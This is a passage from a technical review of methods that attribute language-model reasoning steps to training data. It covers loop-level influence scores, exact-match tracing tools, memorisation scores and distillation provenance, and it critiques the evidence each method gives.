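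Top-token averages also don't sum across steps, because the ten best training tokens can differ from one step to the next. Averaging only the top tokens is a repair for dilution, but it can make opposing effects harder to see because it leaves out negative scores. Document A's score, for example, would include its subtractions but not its additions.

### Dividing influence between loops

Kaissis and colleagues also divide the test side, but the steps they study are internal. They study looped transformers, which pass their input through the same block of layers repeatedly before answering. These models can use more computation on a hard problem by looping more times, without writing any text. The method, Step-Decomposed Influence, splits a TracIn score into one part for each loop.

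The split is possible because every loop uses the same parameters. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w = 2$, starts with the number 1 and, in each loop, multiplies by $w$ and adds 1. It gets 3 after the first loop and 7 after the second. If $w$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$ in the second loop only, the output rises by $3\delta$. If it rises in the first loop only, the output rises by $2\delta$. If it rises in both, the output rises by about $5\delta$, which matches the ordinary derivative of 5.

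For a real model, write $\phi_t(r)$ for the part of the test gradient that comes from using the block's parameters in loop $t$. The score for that loop is

$$\mathcal{I}_t(z, r) = \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \phi_t(r, \theta_i), \qquad \sum_t \mathcal{I}_t(z, r) = \text{TracIn}(z, r).$$

As before, $z$ is the training example, $r$ is the test example and $\eta_i$ is the step size at checkpoint $i$. The gradients cover only the parameters of the looped block.

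The training gradient can be split in the same way, which gives a table with a row for each loop on the training example and a column for each loop on the test example:

$$\mathcal{I}_{u,t}(z, r) = \sum_i \eta_i \, \phi_u(z, \theta_i) \cdot \phi_t(r, \theta_i).$$

With 32 loops on each side, the table has 1,024 cells. The published experiments use only the column totals, which break the score down by test loop but not by training loop.

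### Making the scores affordable

Storing a separate gradient for every example and every loop takes too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients while computing them. The basic technique assigns each entry of a gradient to one of $m$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the contents of each bucket. On average, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals. A related technique, TensorSketch, works directly from each layer's inputs and output gradients, so it never forms the full gradient matrix.

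They tested this on a 135-million-parameter model with 32 loops and 2,048 buckets for each of 48 groups of parameters. The buckets replaced about 100 million numbers with about 98,000, so a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory could fit 40 examples in a batch instead of 4. The loop scores had a relative error of 3.9%, and their totals had an error of 2.2%.

The compression can still be too rough for some scores. Kaissis and colleagues prove that the typical error for one pair of gradients is at most $\sqrt{6/m + 4/m^2}$ times the product of their lengths, where $m$ is the number of buckets. With 2,048 buckets, this limit is 5.4% of the product. Two almost unrelated gradients have a dot product much smaller than this limit, so the error could flip its sign. An analyst looking for positive and negative effects that cancel should therefore recompute the important scores without compression.

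### Three experiments with looped models

The first experiment used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The model trained on strings of up to about 20 digits and then solved 40-digit strings with perfect accuracy. On the string 0101..., the influence of the training examples rose and fell every four loops, which suggested the model was cycling through four internal states.

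Kaissis and colleagues confirmed this by examining the states directly. States four loops apart were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The researchers also replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned an answer to each of the four states. This simplified version was always right on alternating strings and right about 93% of the time on the ordinary 40-digit test strings. Influence scores helped them form the idea, but the model's confidence in the correct answer followed the same four-loop cycle, so they might have found it without any training data.

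In the second experiment, a model solved Sudoku puzzles in 32 loops. For each loop, Kaissis and colleagues added up the absolute scores of 512 training puzzles. The total decreased more slowly on harder test puzzles, where extra loops also improved accuracy most.

Training puzzles with many empty cells accounted for 38.9% of the influence on the hardest test puzzles, compared with 27.9% for the easy ones. But the influence of these hard training puzzles came only slightly later than that of easy training puzzles. The second half of the loops contained 25.3% of the influence for the hard puzzles and 24.3% for the easy ones, a statistically significant difference.

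The third experiment used a chat model with 328 million parameters, trained with an average of four loops. Kaissis and colleagues measured the influence of training problems on test problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Influence grew almost geometrically from loop to loop, and the last loop usually contributed at least half of the total. This held whether the model ran for a few loops or 16. They suggest that the model tracks how far through the loops it is.

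A simpler explanation may be that the gradient halves each time it passes back through a loop. The last loop would then contribute about half of the total and the last four about 94%, however many loops there are, even if the model didn't track its own progress. Changing the internal state and checking whether the model loses track would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Evidence of cancellation

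None of these experiments measures how often opposing effects cancel. The Sudoku totals use absolute values, which remove the signs, and the GSM8K results add up the scores of many training examples. Kaissis and colleagues list detecting cancellation as a use of their method, but they report no case of it in their February 2026 preprint. In a lay summary of the later conference version, they say the experiments show that the method can detect cancellation, but they give no figures.

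Lee et al. (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that one example's influence on another can change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. They confirmed this in a toy model and found shifts in token-level influence at known stages of language model training.

TracIn adds up a training example's scores over checkpoints, so the total could be misleading if the score changes sign during training. A worksheet might score +0.4 on a step at an early checkpoint, when the model is learning to use parentheses, and −0.3 at a later one. The sum of +0.1 would make the worksheet look almost irrelevant. Keeping a separate score for each checkpoint would show both effects.

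### From loops to written steps

Scores for written steps also sum exactly and form the same kind of table, and the same compression would work on them. But the analyst has to choose a rule for where each written step begins and ends, whereas the model's design sets these boundaries for loops.

Scores for loops and written steps also mean different things. A looped model has one loss at the end, so a loop's score describes how training changed the final answer through that loop. A written step has its own log-probability, so its score usually describes why the model wrote that step. A closer equivalent of a loop score would split the gradient of the final answer's log-probability according to where in the trace each part arises. Those parts would add up to the answer's score, but they wouldn't explain the wording of the steps.

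Loops also pass numbers to each other, and a gradient can track an early loop's effect through all the later ones. Written steps pass on both numbers and sampled words, so a gradient computed on a fixed trace misses part of a document's total effect.

Cancellation in written traces would be simple to measure by dividing the absolute value of each document's total score by the sum of the absolute values of its step scores. The ratio is 1 when all the effects have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. In the earlier example, documents B and C get 1, while document A gets 0.07 divided by 0.57, or about 0.12.

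A low ratio doesn't by itself show a meaningful conflict, though. If a document's scores on 50 steps were equal in size with random signs, the ratio would average about 0.11, so noise alone can produce a low ratio in a long trace. Repeating the calculation on a second model, trained on the same data in a different order, would help distinguish conflict from noise. If a worksheet really makes one step more likely and the next less likely, its scores on those steps should have the same signs in both models.

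## Are reasoning steps copied from training text or built from learned procedures?

Available evidence suggests that models solve simple mathematics problems mainly with procedures learned from many documents, although they may have memorised short calculations such as "7 - 4 = 3". A model can do both in one trace, applying a general method to new numbers and filling in a product it has memorised. The most direct test for copying is to search the training data for the exact words of a step.

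### Searching for exact words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that runs this search for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it covers the whole training set, which has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool divides the response into matching spans but doesn't compute influence scores. It works in five stages:

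1. Find every span of the response that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break. Discard any span that lies inside a longer match.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keep the spans with the smallest products. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
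3. Retrieve up to 10 documents for each remaining span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlighted passage.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the response as the search terms.

The first stage is fast because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the tool looks up where the response from that word onward would fit in the list. The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. An average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

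One of the published examples is a reasoning step. OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from the AIME 2024 competition, and its trace included the calculation

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210.$$

The tool found this calculation word for word in the post-training data.

The second stage makes the tool less suitable for simple arithmetic. "3 * 7 = 21" is short and consists of common tokens, so the filter will often discard it even though it surely occurs in the training data. A step without a highlight may still have exact matches. Because spans stop at full stops and line breaks, the tool also can't show that a model copied several consecutive lines of working.

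### Merged spans that occur nowhere

When OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans, it can highlight a passage that no document contains. Suppose a model writes "multiply the result by 7: 3 * 7 = 21". One document contains "multiply the result by 7", and another contains "by 7: 3 * 7 = 21". The two spans overlap, so OLMoTrace highlights the whole line, and a reader could easily think the model copied it from one document.

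When the tool merges two overlapping spans, the merged text never occurs as a whole in the training data. If it did, the first stage would have found it as one long match and discarded the two shorter ones.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, an open-source tool that merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the training data. One mode lets spans continue across sentences and lines, which makes the tool better suited to checking whether a model copied several steps together. In tests on 360 passages taken from training documents, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time.

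### Little overlap in moral reasoning

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used the OLMoTrace procedure to study how the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reasons about moral questions. The model had to write out its thinking, give a decision and add a short explanation. Across 26,382 English responses, about 3.1% of the tokens matched the retrieved training text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the thinking, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision.

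Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't simply reproduce memorised moral judgments. But the decision was a single number, such as 0 or 1, so it had almost no text that could match training text. The difference between thinking and explanation is also hard to interpret, since the thinking may be longer.

The low overlap also partly reflects the search settings. The 3.1% figure is an average of span density, which the search capped at 5%, so it couldn't have been much higher however much the model had copied. Some matches were phrases the model repeated from the question, and others were standard wording such as "Step 1:".

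Correct and incorrect responses had nearly the same overlap, about 3.1% each. If the model reached correct judgments by copying, we would expect more overlap in the correct responses.

Post-training data supplied 2.8% of the documents retrieved as matches for English responses, but according to Liu and colleagues it makes up only about 0.05% of the documents in the training set. It therefore appeared about 50 times as often as its share of the training set would suggest. The model may have learned the form of its reasoning from worked answers in post-training, although answers to similar instructions would share some phrases anyway.

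### Why a match shows neither cause nor origin

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The model might have written the same step without that document in its training data, because it could have learned the step from other copies or worked it out. A model that has learned the formula for combinations will write the AIME calculation above whether or not it has seen those particular numbers.

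A match doesn't identify the origin of a step either. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and OLMoTrace shows at most 10 of them. The model may also have learned the step from a document that expresses it differently, which a search for exact words would miss.

Short matches with training data are also common in ordinary text. Barmina and colleagues had three models continue natural sentences that didn't occur in their training data. The longest match in each continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. A line such as "3 * 7 = 21" has only about eight tokens, so a match of that length is weak evidence of copying.

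### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

The documents that state a fact are often not the ones that change the model's prediction of it. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to measure stating a fact and changing the prediction separately, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. They tested the model on 5,415 short prompts, such as one asking which country a college is in. Each passage received one score for each answer, so this was example-level credit.

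TrackStar first converts the gradient of each passage and each answer into a shorter list of numbers:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ rescales each component of the gradient by its typical size. $P$ is a random projection that shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share. The score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors.

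Chang and colleagues estimated $R$ partly from the test questions' gradients, because otherwise the highest-ranked passages often just resembled the question template. This could help with reasoning steps, since many equations share the same layout. But if all the test questions use the same procedure, $R$ could also hide that procedure's influence.

To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more update and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. They averaged this change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each question. They measured how well a method finds statements of the fact by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top-ranked passage always states the fact and 0.5 if the highest-ranked passage that states it is always in second place.

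| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (search by similarity of meaning) | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The passages TrackStar retrieved had about 2.5 times the effect of those BM25 retrieved, although they stated the fact less often. In a second test, limited to sentences from Wikipedia, sentences annotated as linked to the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%.

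Some of the influential passages supported an answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other passages were irrelevant. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was about a podcast.

The extra update shows how a passage would change the finished model, but the passage may have had a different effect during training. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn common facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. The test also suits TrackStar because both rely on gradients at the end of training.

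### Ranking five million documents

The founding study of how pretraining data influences reasoning, by Ruis and colleagues, used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points, the smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The researchers chose tasks that each model solved at least 80% of the time.

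For each question, they ranked 5 million 512-token pretraining documents by their EK-FAC influence on the model's response. The sample, about 2.5 billion tokens, was drawn from across pretraining. The documents' gradients came from the base models, but the responses came from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores therefore leave out the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the models how to lay out their steps.

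The researchers then looked for answers in the top 500 documents, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks. For a reasoning question, they counted the answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as "7 - 4 = 3" in one and "3 * 7 = 21" in another.

| Result | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
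| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% figure doesn't quite match the rest of the paper, which reports finding answers to two of the 40 reasoning questions, or 5%. Either way, the difference from the factual questions is large.

Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample to check whether it contained the answers to reasoning steps at all. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to a step. For one question, they found the full answer spread over two documents, ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second was close to the bottom, which means it made the response less likely.

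Some of the other documents ranked fairly high without reaching the top 500. For the question (5 + 4) * 2, a document containing "4+5=9" ranked 2,140th, in the top 0.05%. It was a post about a number puzzle, with long lists of sums.

A worksheet on the order of operations ranked second for the question (5 - 3) * 12 and includes the subtraction 5 - 3. But it was also among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably came from showing how to work through such expressions. By comparison, a list of trivia questions that gave the height of Mount Everest ranked first for the question about the mountain's height but reached the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

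For the slope questions, the high-ranking documents often explained the method. Ruis and colleagues found seven documents that calculate a slope in code and 13 that give the formula. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula.

### Shared influence across questions

If a document teaches a procedure, it should influence the answers to all the questions that use it. For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated how strongly the two questions' influence scores correlated across all 5 million documents. Questions from the same reasoning task were often positively correlated, most strongly for the slope questions with the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most pairs from different reasoning tasks.

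Similar wording could also produce correlations, so they repeated the experiment with control questions that looked alike but needed no calculation. One gave the slope of a line as -22 and then asked for the slope. Most of the correlations disappeared. After looking at examples, they concluded that the procedure explained most of the original correlation and the layout of the steps explained some of it.

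Single documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, per unit of information in the response, and their influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. For the larger model, however, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This may be noise, because the top document in the most extreme case was unrelated to the question.

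Code was heavily overrepresented among the documents that most influenced reasoning. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied about 50 times its expected share of the top 50 documents for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. But code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, so some of it made the models' reasoning less likely.

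### Whole responses and single steps

Ruis and colleagues didn't divide the training documents or the model's responses into steps. Their finding about steps comes from searching the documents for the answers to individual steps and checking how the documents containing them ranked. A document that made "7 - 4 = 3" more likely but other steps less likely could therefore rank low, because the effects could cancel out.

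The model's confidence could also make the documents behind an arithmetic step hard to find, as it did for the invented functions in the controlled benchmark. If the model is almost certain of the "3" after "7 - 4 =", the score for the whole response mostly reflects less certain choices, such as whether to begin with "First, let's evaluate". The documents that taught the subtraction could then rank low even if the model had memorised the answer from them.

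This may explain part of the difference between reasoning and factual questions. Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and the models probably assigned lower probability to those answers than to the answers to small sums. We could check by scoring only the tokens of the step "7 - 4 = 3", using log-odds for both the step and the documents. If pages containing the subtraction then moved to the top, the original rankings would be weak evidence against memorisation.

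### Rare documents and common sums

Ruis and colleagues consider a rival explanation that would reverse their conclusion. The full pretraining data might include highly influential documents that contain the answers but are so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens misses them. The sample would then contain only documents with little influence on reasoning.

They think this is unlikely for three reasons. First, the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant to the questions, and many step answers appeared in the sample but didn't rank high. Second, the scores were correlated across questions from the same task. Third, these results didn't hold for the control questions. They add that a model is unlikely to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

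The last point seems the most convincing. The correlations show that the models learned something general, but they can't rule out additional rare documents outside the sample. Small sums, however, are very common. The factual questions also support this point. Some were very obscure, such as the year a particular library opened, yet the same sample contained influential documents with the answers to many factual questions.

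Memorisation is more of a concern for small sums. As with other duplicates, the model could have memorised "7 - 4 = 3" from many pages together without any single page ranking in the top 500. Ruis and colleagues' arithmetic results fit this explanation about as well as they fit a learned subtraction procedure.

The slope questions are better evidence for procedures because they involve larger numbers, as in 74 - 93 = -19, and exact copies of these calculations are much less common. Outside the top 500, the search found answers to only three steps for the slope and linear-equation questions combined. The models could hardly have copied most of these calculations, and the documents with the general formula ranked high.

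Even so, the model may have copied the wording around the numbers. The smaller model began one solution by listing the coordinates of the two points, then took the difference in each. This layout could come from a few worked examples, while the method came from many sources. A score for the whole response can't separate the layout's sources from the method's.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether their influence scores identify data that affects accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes some counting and arithmetic, and then retrained it without 2,000 of them. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those chosen by TracIn, and 38% after removing those chosen by EK-FAC. This supports the method, but only for fine-tuning examples and short answers. They didn't retrain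 a model without the slope documents.

### Measuring memorisation token by token

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents STIM, a method that gives every token in a reasoning step three memorisation scores. STIM compares the model's predictions with word counts from a whole corpus, so it doesn't attribute tokens to particular training documents.

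For each token, the method takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely. It then checks whether the more likely candidates are also the ones that occur more often in the corpus with certain words from the context. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, so it is 1 if they have the same order. The three scores use different words:

- The local score uses the words immediately before the token.
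- The mid-range score uses important words from the part of the response already written.
- The long-range score uses important words from the question.

In one example, a model asked to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting.

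They tested a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on four tasks: school mathematics problems, bare formulas, counting items in a list, and capitalising titles. Each task had a familiar version and an unusual one, for example with larger numbers or numbers in binary. For each version, they sampled 200 responses with wrong answers and 200 with correct ones. A scoring model picked out the first faulty step in each wrong response, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it.

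The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens in the familiar mathematics problems and 47% in the unusual ones. Across all tasks, the figure ranged from 44% to 67%. In the familiar versions, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones. In the unusual versions, incorrect steps had the higher scores, which suggests that the model fell back on common patterns that didn't fit.

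The scores also helped find errors. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token. Using any one of the three types of score worked nearly as well as taking the highest of the three.

Li and colleagues repeated the main analyses for two of the tasks on a 7-billion-parameter model. The local score was highest for 57% of the wrong tokens in the familiar mathematics problems and 42% in the unusual ones. The other main findings also held, so the results aren't specific to one model size, but the two models share the same architecture and training data.

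### What the memorisation scores measure

One of the three scores is always the highest, even when all are low, so the 67% doesn't mean that memorisation caused two thirds of the errors. Li and colleagues don't report how often the local score is highest for correct tokens. If that figure were also 67%, we would learn nothing about errors from the result.

A high score can also come from real knowledge. Suppose the model's top candidates after "3 * 7 =" are 21, 24 and 28, in that order, and the corpus contains "3 * 7 = 21" thousands of times and the two mistakes only occasionally. The model's ranking then nearly matches the ranking by corpus frequency, so the score is high. But a model that actually multiplied the numbers would also put 21 first, and 21 is the most frequent answer in the corpus because most people who write out this product get it right.

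The unusual questions were harder as well as rarer. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but arithmetic with binary numbers or decimals would be harder even for a model that had memorised nothing. A fairer comparison would use equally difficult problems that differ only in how often their numbers or phrases occur in the training text.

Li and colleagues counted words in Dolma 1.7, which they describe as the model's pretraining data, but Liu and colleagues list a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The counts may therefore only approximate those in the tested models' training data, although phrases common in one collection are probably common in the other.

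### Planting problems in the training data

Experiments that control the training data avoid some of these difficulties. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with synthetic mathematics problems. They knew how complex these problems were, so they could test the model on more complex ones.

The model solved some problems more complex than any of the planted ones. In one case, it wrote an optimal solution to a problem that needed 11 steps. It could not have copied that solution whole from the planted data, so it must have combined steps in a new way. However, its accuracy fell quickly as the problems became more complex, so the procedure it had learned was unreliable.

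The model may still have memorised the individual calculations within those solutions. A similar experiment could test this by leaving certain calculations out of the planted problems while keeping the methods. If the model did equally well on steps that needed the missing calculations, it would have learned to carry them out. If it set up those steps correctly but got the numbers wrong, it would have learned the method and memorised the arithmetic.

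## Which sentences did a distilled model get from its teacher?

In reasoning distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher's reasoning traces for a set of questions. On a new question, the student might write as the teacher would or as it did before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces reasoning distillation provenance tracing, a method for distinguishing the two. The method splits the student's test output into sentences and attributes each one to a model rather than to a training example.

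Liu and colleagues take the text the distilled model wrote and compute how probable it is under the teacher, the original student (before distillation) and the distilled model itself. A more direct check would be to have the teacher continue the trace from every sentence boundary and compare its sentences with the distilled model's, but this would take a huge amount of sampling, and the similarity of two sentences is hard to measure.

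### Scoring one trace with three models

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a trace from the distilled model on a test question.
2. Cut the trace wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a capital letter, with or without a space between them. Special markers, such as the one that opens the reasoning, count as separate sentences.
3. Run all three models on the finished text and record the probability of each token given everything before it.
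4. For each sentence and each model, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

For a sentence with tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and prefix $c$, the geometric mean is

$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(s_j \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{j-1})\Big).$$

The cutting rule is close to the sentence rule discussed earlier and has similar gaps. For example, it doesn't split "7 - 4 = 3. 3 * 7 = 21." because a digit follows the full stop.

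Liu and colleagues compare sentences because the teacher and the student may split the same text into different tokens. The geometric mean doesn't fully solve this. If a sentence has a total probability of 0.25 under both models, but one tokenizer splits it into two tokens and the other into four, the geometric means are 0.50 and 0.71. Differences this large are probably rare in ordinary English, but they could matter for numbers and formulas.

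### The four classes

Write $p_S$, $p_T$ and $p_D$ for the geometric means under the original student, the teacher and the distilled model. Two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, decide the class. A sentence gets the first label in this table whose condition it meets:

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shared | No two of the three probabilities differ by more than $\alpha$ |
| Teacher | $p_T - p_S > \beta$ |
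| Student | $p_S - p_T > \beta$ |
| Boosted | $p_T$ and $p_S$ differ by less than $\beta$ |

The order matters because a shared sentence usually also meets the condition for a boosted one. Boosted sentences are ones that the teacher and the original student were about equally likely to write, and that distillation typically made more likely.

Suppose the distilled model writes "Wait, that's wrong." and all three models split it into four tokens. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

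| Model | Token probabilities | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0.01, 0.80, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Teacher | 0.40, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Distilled model | 0.50, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 |

Let $\alpha$ be 0.10 and $\beta$ be 0.15. The original student's geometric mean is far more than 0.10 below the other two, so the sentence isn't shared. The teacher's geometric mean exceeds the original student's by almost 0.5, so this is a teacher sentence. Most of the gap comes from "Wait", which the original student would almost never write here. If the original student's geometric mean had been 0.62, the sentence would count as boosted.

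Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after showing ten annotators charts of the three probabilities along a trace and asking which differences looked negligible. They chose $\beta$ separately for each model and benchmark. They computed what share of each trace fell into each class and kept the value that made the classes' shares overlap least, which was always 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. A clean separation doesn't prove that the labels are right, but the differences between correct and incorrect traces kept the same direction when Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$.

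The class names can be misleading. The rule for teacher sentences doesn't use the distilled model's probability, so a sentence with a probability of 0.30 under the original student, 0.32 under the distilled model and 0.60 under the teacher is a teacher sentence, although distillation hardly changed it. With a $\beta$ of 0.15, a sentence at 0.60 both before and after distillation counts as boosted if the teacher's value is 0.72. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 is small enough for a sentence to count as shared, but it makes a 20-token sentence about 27 times more likely.

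### Where teacher sentences appear

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two models that DeepSeek distilled, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800 examples. They sampled 16 traces per question on AIME 2024 and 8 per question on GPQA-D, a subset of GPQA. For each sentence position, they computed the share of traces with each class of sentence.

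Teacher sentences were relatively common near the start of traces. The original student can't properly produce the marker that opens the reasoning, which may affect the next few sentences. Traces also tend to begin by analysing the question and planning, which Liu and colleagues suggest is characteristic of the teacher. They think the marker's effect is limited, because boosted sentences become common soon afterwards.

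Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences, averaged over positions. When the sentences were sorted by behaviour, nearly all shared sentences carried the solution forward. Student sentences already included some checking and changes of approach, and boosted sentences included more. So distillation seems to have strengthened habits the student already had. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) makes a similar point about small datasets such as LIMO, which produce strong behaviour only when the skill is already within the base model's reach.

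In the 7-billion-parameter model, almost every sentence after about 4,000 tokens was labeled a teacher sentence. The other two models showed no such change. This happened because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student before distillation, can only handle about 4,000 tokens of text. Past that point its predictions presumably get worse for any sentence, so even "7 - 4 = 3" could get the teacher label. The model did learn to write at this length through distillation, but the label is little evidence of where it learned subtraction.

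Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results from a control with the wrong teacher. They took a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the analysis with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in place of the real teacher. Teacher sentences became the least common class and student sentences were relatively common, so the labels do depend on the actual teacher. A stricter control would use a false teacher that writes much like the real one.

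### Do teacher sentences lead to correct answers?

On both benchmarks, teacher sentences were more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones for both DeepSeek models. In LIMO-v2, this was clear only early in the trace. Boosted sentences were more common in the DeepSeek models' incorrect traces, but late in LIMO-v2's reasoning they were more common in correct traces. Liu and colleagues conclude that some of a small student's habits aren't worth activating. LIMO-v2 is larger than the other models but also had an unusually small training set, so we can't tell which explains the difference.

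The difference in the share of teacher sentences between correct and incorrect traces can be small. For LIMO-v2, the differences over the first 400 positions add up to between 7.09 and 9.41, depending on the benchmark and on whether DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B was the teacher. The average is about 2 percentage points per position.

This correlation could arise in at least two ways without the teacher's sentences causing the right answers. One is that the comparison pools all the questions, so correct traces come disproportionately from easy questions, which may call for different kinds of sentences. Comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same question would remove this problem.

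The other explanation is that a strong model gives low probability to mistakes. After "3 * 7 =", the teacher would give 21 a much higher probability than 28, so the faulty line would rarely be a teacher sentence. Correct traces would then contain more teacher sentences even if the student had learned to multiply elsewhere.

An intervention gives better evidence that a teacher's choices can improve a trace. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student solve mathematics problems and replaced some of its tokens with the choices of a 4-billion-parameter teacher, without changing the student's parameters. With about 408 replacements per trace, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. A single replacement in a failed trace raised the success rate by only 1.41 percentage points.

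So the teacher's advantage seems to build up over many small choices, and we shouldn't expect one teacher sentence to determine the answer. Li and colleagues also found that training students to agree with the teacher more often didn't consistently improve accuracy.

Agreement with a teacher is also common in traces that fail. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, studied an 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. About 68% of all tokens in the student's responses were ones the two models agreed on in a response with a wrong final answer. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that its two models disagreed almost as much on correct mathematics traces as on incorrect ones. These studies compare the teacher with the current student, whereas provenance tracing compares it with the original student. But they show that a sentence the teacher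 would also have written can be part of a wrong solution.

### Choosing training traces by their teacher sentences

If teacher sentences help, training on more of them should produce a better student. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method they call teacher-guided data selection. The distilled model doesn't exist before training, so they use only $\beta$ and three classes: teacher, student and common. For each training question, they take several responses from the same teacher and keep the one with the most teacher sentences.

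They compared this with choosing a response at random and with GRAPE, an earlier method that prefers the response with the highest probability under the student. All three produce training sets with the same number of examples. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Teacher and student | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
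| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The gains over random choice are 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. In a further test with 10,000 science questions, accuracy on GPQA-D rose from 39.9% to 42.9%, and scores on all four mathematics benchmarks also improved. The first model in the table also wrote more teacher sentences on AIME 2024 than its randomly selected counterpart.

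However, a response with more teacher sentences is usually also a longer response. Liu and colleagues tried other selection rules on the first pair of models:

| Selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most teacher sentences | 58.7% |
| Longest response | 57.9% |
| Highest proportion of teacher sentences | 56.4% |
| Random | 56.2% |
| Fewest teacher sentences | 55.0% |

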